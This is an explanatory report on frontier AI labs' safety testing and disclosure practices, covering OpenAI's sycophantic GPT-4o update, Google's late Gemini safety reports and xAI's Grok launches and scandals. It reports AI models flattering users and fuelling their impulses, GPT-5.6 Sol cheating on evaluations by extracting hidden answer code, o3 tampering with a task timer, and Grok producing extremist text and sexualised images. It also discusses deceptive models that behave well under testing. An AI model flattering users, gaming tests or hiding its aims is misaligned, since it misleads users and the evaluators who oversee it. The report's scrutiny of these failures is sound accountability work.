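On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the end of that week it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review of its decision to release the update.

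OpenAI traced the fault to training. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

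Automated tests of the update's behaviour before launch generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track progress over time. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

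OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions, even though the automated tests and users' reactions were both favourable. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

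The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had used those same ratings to train the updated model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well in the A/B test because it flattered users. Of the checks in the process, only the expert testers had a chance of noticing the problem, and OpenAI gave their opinion the least weight.

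OpenAI's review is the fullest published account of a frontier lab overriding its own testers. The testers' warning was vague, however. OpenAI does not say how often its experts feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and a lab that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. The review also does not mention a shortage of time or a rival's launch. A longer A/B test would probably have collected more approval from users. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a rule that a serious doubt about behaviour could stop a launch even when the metrics were good.

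OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of impressions alone. It also planned to let volunteers test early in some cases, and said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI followed a similar rule when it required an alignment test before its staff could use Astra, but outsiders cannot tell how often such tests have blocked a model.

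The episode partly supports the argument for learning from release. Within two days, real users exposed a fault that OpenAI's whole process had missed, and the company could reverse the change quickly because GPT-4o was a closed model. But the update had gone from a small test group to everyone in about two days. A slower rollout, with someone reading the conversations as well as counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, might have revealed the same fault while affecting far fewer people.

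### The promise to the superalignment team

A company also makes choices about safety long before any launch, when it allocates its computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other jobs.

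For the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its allocation in the company's quarterly budget was much smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The promise is hard to judge because OpenAI apparently never told the team how to count the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That would fit the last reading, which is the most generous to OpenAI, but most of the total would then have been due in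 the fourth year, and the team lasted less than a year.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that he disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" and had reached a breaking point, as CNN (2024) reported. In the same series of posts, he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him in a reply that said safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

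Leike's account carries more weight than most anonymous ones because he gave his name, had run one of the company's main safety teams, and was describing decisions that affected him directly. But it concerns money, computers and priorities, and he did not point to a particular test that OpenAI had skipped. Competition may not be the whole explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get chips after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned. Sutskever was sidelined, and he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had struggled to get chips from the beginning.

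Others might have stayed quiet because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until that changed, former employees' public silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

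### What testers said in 2026

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers again complained that they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and there was a cap on how much they could send through it. They reached the cap quickly and could not finish large tests before the release. Axios did not tie these complaints to a particular lab, so they are evidence about the industry and only indirectly about OpenAI.

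Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought the short windows, the limited connections and the cost of tests all had one cause. Labs let testers in voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side." METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access and free use of the models from the companies it evaluates. Good tests have also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

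OpenAI treated METR better that summer than these complaints suggest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without its safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it had tested the safeguards for GPT-5.6 more intensively than for any earlier release, and was still testing while a limited group used the model.

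METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. It changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

METR also relies partly on the company's word. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR, among other things, that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR assumed that these statements were true and said it had not verified them. Such assurances are still useful. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that a checklist of them had made it more confident in its results for GPT-5. They also commit a company to specific claims that could later be shown to be false.

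Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, has a more basic objection to measuring the weeks before a release. He wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal testing. Internal testing had just led to the Hugging Face breach. Hobbhahn thinks outside testers should start while a lab is still training a model, and that even a generous window just before launch would come too late for some of the worst risks.

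### Does a shorter window mean less testing?

Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which draws on the Financial Times. A team with a week would have missed them unless it already knew where to look. Testers in 2025 knew more about where to look and had tools that didn't exist in 2022. A week of testing in 2025 may well have covered more than a week in 2022, but it is unlikely to have covered as much as six months.

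The number of days alone doesn't show how much work testers could do, which also depends on the speed of their connection to the model. If a lab doubled the testing time but halved that speed, testers could collect only as much data as before. METR's standard suite had 170 tasks and allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so one attempt at every task could take 5.44 billion tokens. If the lab's connection handled a million tokens a minute, which is an invented figure, that run would take 3.8 days. If three organisations shared the connection equally, it would take more than 11 days, and a tester with a week could not finish. METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and at that budget the same shared run would take less than two days.

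More testing time doesn't always produce a reliable result either. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI. Another week of the same tests would have produced more attempts and probably more cheating. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on and people to review what the model had done.

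To tell whether a lab tested less, outsiders would need to know how many attempts the testers made at each task, how much computing each attempt could use, how many hours people spent reading the results, and which tests the lab repeated on the final version. Labs publish some of this, but rarely in a form that lets anyone compare one model with the next. The most useful figure would be the share of planned tests completed, provided the lab wrote the plan before setting the launch date. With that figure for GPT-4o, OpenAI could have shown that a week was enough, as its representative said, or the staff who complained could have pointed to what was missing.

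## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late or missing safety reports

Outsiders can compare the tests run on different models only if labs publish reports on those tests. On 25 March 2025, Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the best AI model in the world, without publishing a safety report. Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety", as Transformer pointed out in *Google breaks its promises*. Google released the safety documents later, in stages.

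| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days since public access |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model itself, labelled experimental | 0 |
| 16 April | A six-page model card | 22 |
| 28 April | A mention of "third party external testers", without names | 34 |
| 9 May | A revised card | 45 |
| Late June | A longer report | About 90 |

In the first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". In the introduction to the revised card of 9 May, Google dropped the second promise and noted only that it might update its cards with new evaluations. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager", according to Fortune.

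The longer report was more substantial. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared several labs' reports in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated Google's account of its biological and chemical weapons tests as moderately detailed, with numerical results and other AI models' scores for comparison. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus was more detailed, with more than ten such tests over 16 pages. DeepSeek had published no such tests for its R1 model. Google had results to show by the summer, but people had already been using the model for three months.

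### What Google had promised

In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models when they released them to the public. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro with this promise and another that Google made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies at the summit agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment.

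Google said in its defence that the March version was experimental and that it had tested the model before release. It called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its AI safety commitments, in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. PauseAI's page for the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned that if companies treated such commitments as optional, this could lead to "a dangerous race" to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the letter asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working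 with government testers, and to publish a specific timeline for its safety reports.

PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* argues that Google broke the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first model card came almost a month after public access and did not mention outside testing. This charge is debatable, since Google could have assessed the risks in time and written them up late, and the promise set no deadline for publication. PauseAI's stronger charge is that Google explicitly broke its promise to explain how outsiders were involved, because it did not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Google could have kept that promise in one sentence, even if no government had taken part.

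Google eventually named one government tester, the UK's AISI. In its reply to the letter, it said that AISI and other outside testers check its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but anyone who read only the first would probably have assumed that AISI tested the model before its release.

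### What counts as a release, and as a frontier model

OpenAI gave a different reason for omitting a safety report. On 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first card, it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, although the model beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a system card (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

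Google's promise to the White House covered significant public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier, and Google itself decided whether a release qualified. Few people would have denied that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model, but Google could argue that an experimental version was not yet a full release. OpenAI also decided whether its own promise applied to GPT-4.1, and it could argue that the model, though clearly released, was not at the frontier.

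Both arguments have some merit. An experimental model may change every few weeks, so a card written at release could soon be out of date. But calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous if it helps somebody plan an attack. The label can also postpone a report indefinitely. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

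OpenAI's argument is stronger for dangerous abilities than for safeguards. When it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, OpenAI said the model added no new kinds of input or output and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a published system card. If o3 could not give serious help with a biological weapon, a less capable model probably couldn't either. But o3's card could not show how well GPT-4.1 resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Test results for this were available by the ChatGPT launch. On one academic jailbreak test, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind both o3 and the smaller, older GPT-4o-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. It scored 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people. Developers who had built products on GPT-4.1 in April would have had good reason to want both results.

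A promise would be harder to avoid if "release" meant the first day the public could use a model and "frontier" depended on a measure the company did not choose. Laws that now require safety reports have had to define the same terms.

### No test, no report or a late report

When a lab launches a model without a safety report, it may have skipped the tests, run them and kept the results private, or run them and published the results late. Skipping the tests is the most serious, because then nobody knows how dangerous the model is. If the lab ran the tests but published nothing, it had results to base its launch decision on, but outsiders can't check that decision. A late report lets them check it, but only after people have started using the model.

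Lateness is the easiest failing to prove because it takes only two dates, the model's release and the safety report's publication, but someone has to record them at the time. Google DeepMind's page gives only one date for each model card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that date is 27 June 2025, when the card was last updated. The page does not show that Google first published the card on 16 April, three weeks after the model became public.

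Outsiders can also see when a lab has published no report, as with GPT-4.1 and, that July, xAI's Grok 4, but they can't tell from this whether the lab ran any tests. A late report doesn't fully settle whether the lab tested the model before launch, because it may have run some of the tests afterward. To rule this out, the lab would have to give the date of each test and the version of the model it tested.

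Proof that a lab skipped a test usually has to come from inside the lab. Google has admitted that AISI, a government body, did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Outsiders have only Google's word that the rest of the pre-launch testing happened. The record therefore proves that Google published its safety report late and was slow to say who had tested the model, but not that it released an untested model.

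### How two indexes score the labs

Two regular indexes compare the labs' disclosures more systematically. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The researchers choose the indicators, ask each company for a report on its flagship model, score the answers and discuss them with the company. For the December 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Google submitted a report on Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI submitted one on o3. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

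Many of the 100 points cover things that have little to do with safety tests, such as the source of the training data, the model's size and its energy use. IBM, which is not a frontier lab, came first with 95.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety and relies more on judgement. The institute's staff use public documents and a questionnaire to the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the areas they know, and may weight the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

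The table gives the latest scores. The company totals for the Transparency Index come from Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*, except xAI's, which comes directly from the researchers. The earlier Safety Index grades come from the institute's winter edition (2025).

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Change from 2024 | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Change |
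|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Down by less than 10 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| Google | 41 | Down by less than 10 | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored before | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |

Some of these changes mean less than they seem to. The Transparency Index used new indicators in 2025 and made several old ones stricter, so a company could lose points without publishing any less. Google and Anthropic faced the same changes and lost fewer than 10 points each, so the stricter marking probably doesn't explain all of Meta's 29-point fall. In the Safety Index, OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its average fell by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary. The overall score is the average of six areas, so OpenAI lost about 0.2 grade points in total, less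 than the step from a B to a B− in a single area.

xAI's fall of 0.52 is too large to be rounding, and amounts to about three full letter grades spread over the six areas. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to its release decisions. But xAI also failed to return the institute's questionnaire for the first time, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, however well it tests its models.

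Neither index can show that the tests behind a report were good. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Even a complete and honest report can describe a poor test. For example, o3 tampered with the timer on one of METR's tasks, and a tester who trusted that timer could have published every score and still misled readers about the model's ability.

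In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes a stricter way to read system cards. A reader should be able to follow the lab's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the lab's countermeasures and the risk that remains. A detailed, candid card can still omit one of these steps, and counting disclosures would not reveal the gap.

Scores that are published only occasionally can also hide late reporting. Google's longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was not available to users in April, but it had been public for more than five months when the Transparency Index came out in December 2025.

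### Google's later reports

Google has been more prompt since then. In November 2025 it published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro and a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Neither document named the outside testers, an omission questioned in a discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Google named several in its launch announcement, including the UK's AISI, which had early access to the model. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) again listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

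Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). It dated the model card 13 October, about when it opened Argon to developers, and published an article on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the same day. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for hacking, and for manipulation. If a card is due when the wider public gets access, Google published Argon's on time, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 22 days late.

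Google announced Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to selected cyber defenders. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release, and published Carbon's scores on several hacking tests at the announcement. Carbon became generally available on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, and Neon followed on 18 November. A version of Google DeepMind's list of model cards with a newest entry from 5 November includes Argon but not Carbon. Only the selected defenders had Carbon at that point, so the missing card does not prove that Google was late. The list's newest entry also predates Neon's release, so the list cannot show whether Neon's card was late.

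Google would find it hard to use either of the 2025 arguments for these two models. It called Carbon "our next frontier model" and advertised Neon's "frontier-level intelligence" in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It had also made Carbon generally available.

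## xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report, and what followed

Google published its main safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three months late. xAI released its most capable model, Grok 4, in July 2025 without any safety report. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has its own app and also replies publicly to users on X, Musk's social network.

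Days before Grok 4's launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), the company then found similar faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI explained both faults publicly, adjusted the model's standing instructions and posted the changes online.

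xAI had not joined the White House promise of 2023, but at the Seoul summit in 2024 it agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be open about how it assessed their risks. It did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card for Grok 4 existed or would appear.

### Whether xAI had tested the model

Two researchers at rival labs objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, he wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also thought Grok's "companion" characters amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own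 safety reports, but said that they, unlike xAI, at least did something to assess safety before release and wrote down what they found.

Barak said he had been reluctant to post because he worked for a competitor. That matters little for the missing card, which anyone could confirm, but it is a reason for caution about the suggestion that xAI had done no tests, since neither man was in a position to know. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said the suggestion was false and that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and he also had an interest because he advised xAI.

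The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Hendrycks was defending tests of Grok 4's capabilities, while Barak was mainly complaining about what it would do for anyone who asked. xAI could have run every test Hendrycks had in mind and still released a model that would explain how to make a chemical weapon.

Outsiders could test Grok 4's safeguards themselves, and an anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". But this did not show whether xAI had failed to test the safeguards or had found them weak and launched anyway, which would be worse.

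### The August framework and model card

About six weeks after the launch, xAI published a safety framework and its first model card. The fullest critique is *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises the labs' safety practices. Its author is plainly hostile but quotes the documents at length.

In the card, xAI said that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, and that the company relied on safeguards to keep people from misusing them. If those safeguards were necessary, and if the LessWrong researcher was right that the model had no meaningful ones at its July launch, then xAI offered Grok 4 to the public for weeks without the protection that its own assessment depended on. The card itself supports the claim that safeguards were needed, but the evidence that they were missing comes from informal tests by outsiders. AI Lab Watch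 reached the same view as those testers.

The new safeguards also didn't work at first. xAI required models with dangerous abilities to answer less than 5% of restricted queries, and it reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful ones, even when testers used jailbreaks. The figure was 14% on AgentHarm, another test of harmful requests. A week after the card came out, AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it stopped doing so soon afterwards.

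Even a model that met the rule might not stop a persistent user. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts aren't independent, which can make things worse because a jailbreak that works once often works again. AI Lab Watch therefore wanted xAI to hire people to attack the safeguards, in addition to measuring an average over a fixed list of questions.

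The card also changed without notice. According to the first version, the UK's AISI had tested Grok 4 and found that, without safeguards, it posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models, and that it fell short of human professionals at hacking. Within two days xAI removed every mention of AISI but left the date on the card unchanged. It kept the conclusion about hacking and attributed it to unnamed "third-party testing". AI Lab Watch did not know why. One possibility is that AISI had not agreed to the wording. The deleted passage gives Hendrycks some support, because it suggests that somebody had seriously tested Grok 4 by August, but it does not date the tests.

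### Honest more than half the time

xAI's framework also had a rule for the danger that a model might deceive people or escape their control. The company would deploy a model if its "dishonesty rate" on a benchmark called MASK was below one in two.

MASK tests whether a model will say something it does not believe when pressured to. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question without the role, and counts the first answer as a lie if the two differ.

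The threshold is looser than it sounds, because refusals and evasive answers don't count as dishonest. A model that lied in 49% of tests, told the truth in 10% and dodged the rest would pass, although it lied in 83% of the cases where it gave a straight answer. The threshold would still exclude some models, including xAI's own Grok 2, which lied in 63% of tests, told the truth in 14% and avoided the question in the rest.

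AI Lab Watch mainly objects that MASK measures the wrong thing. A model that tells a tourist about mammoths is being too obedient to whoever wrote its instructions. People who worry about catastrophe fear a model that has its own aims, behaves well while it thinks it is being tested, and pursues those aims later. Such a model could get a perfect score on MASK. Training a model to do well on MASK would also make its score less informative.

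In xAI's defence, no lab had a benchmark that could rule out this kind of deception, and AI Lab Watch accepted that the danger was still very small in 2025 because models lacked the ability to act on such aims. It also helps that outsiders can check a numerical rule. But xAI presented the MASK score as its test of whether a model was safe to deploy, and a score below 50% gives almost no information about that.

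In the framework, xAI also said it could stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its models. The day it published the framework, news broke that the company had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken xAI's entire code base.

### Millions of sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to undress real women, and some asked it to undress children.

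The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
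| Share of all images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the center also had to judge by appearance who was a child. The center was not disinterested, because Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on X. He lost, and an appeal is pending. The newspaper's estimate was lower but still very large.

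Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. His statement is compatible with the center's estimate, which also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear.

xAI's first response was that "legacy media lies", as Salvaggio (2026) recounts. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, and the following week it said Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to produce bikinis but still dressed women in leotards, and that its app and website still made sexual images in private.

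California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations, and India and Malaysia were also looking into the images. The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is short of a finding that X broke the law. Private lawsuits followed, including a class action that the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed in March on behalf of minors. The plaintiffs allege that xAI also sold access to Grok to other companies' apps, and that xAI's servers produced child abuse material for those apps' customers. xAI has fought some of these lawsuits on procedural grounds. In one deepfake suit, KQED reported, it argued that users had accepted X's choice of a Texas court by clicking "Got it" on a notice.

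### Warnings from inside

The scandal produced better evidence of ignored warnings than the Grok 4 launch had. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents for their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities. The company added the editing tools to X anyway. There had been public warnings too, including a June 2025 post about Grok undressing women that had more than 27 million views.

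The same investigation found that xAI's AI safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms such as cyberattacks, had only two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. The image tools went live on X that same month. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs.

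Former employees were even harsher about how xAI treated safety work. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. This person spoke anonymously and had just left, and "zero" is an exaggeration if the Post's figures are right.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

In June 2026 a former employee, Devin Kim, made similar claims under his own name. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon held a senior position, leading work on the research tools behind Grok. He is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, for retaliation and wrongful dismissal.

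Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained about xAI's neglect of safety, and that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present safety findings to the company's leaders. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba defied Musk, whom Kim does not primarily blame, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that Kim also alleges in the complaint that Ba tried to avoid EU-required safety testing for a model called Grok Code 1, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse.

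The claim about Grok Code 1 is the most serious for the question of speed and safety because, if proven, it would show a senior executive trying to skip a test he knew the company had to do. It should also be easier to settle than most of the dispute, since emails or messages about the tests could confirm or refute it. But Kim's allegations were untested in court when he filed them, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Kim is seeking damages and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers he says he warned about.

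Fortune (2026) described Ba as the co-founder who led both research and safety. If that is right, the person responsible for improving Grok also had the final say, below Musk, on whether it was safe enough. By the time Ba left in February, half of the twelve founders had gone.

### What the company told New York

New York City Council called AI companies to a safety hearing on 5 October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reported that the council subpoenaed xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, which had not agreed to appear. The company still missed the hearing, but testified on 16 October after the council threatened further legal action.

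Kim testified the same day that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time there (BKReader, *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*). That fits the Post's figure of two or three, but he could have been one of the Post's anonymous sources. He also said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang (2026) quotes this part of the testimony in *xAI Safety*.

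The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs. She said under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying, but nobody has shown that she was. Still, it is odd for a company to choose a witness on AI safety who had not heard of an AI safety lawsuit that had been in the news for four months. As a result, SpaceXAI neither confirmed nor denied Kim's account.

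Menin also said she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds. Castillo Madrid answered that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026). X had announced its restrictions on such images nine months earlier.

### The training-data suit

xAI has also gone to court to avoid a legal duty to publish. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a few days before the law took effect. It argued that the summary would give its trade secrets to competitors and that the state was unlawfully forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI therefore still had to comply, but the ruling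 did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

A summary of training data would not reveal whether xAI had tested Grok, so the suit is only indirect evidence about safety. It does show that competition can discourage disclosure for reasons that have little to do with release dates. A lab may withhold information because its rivals could use it, even when publishing it would take no time.

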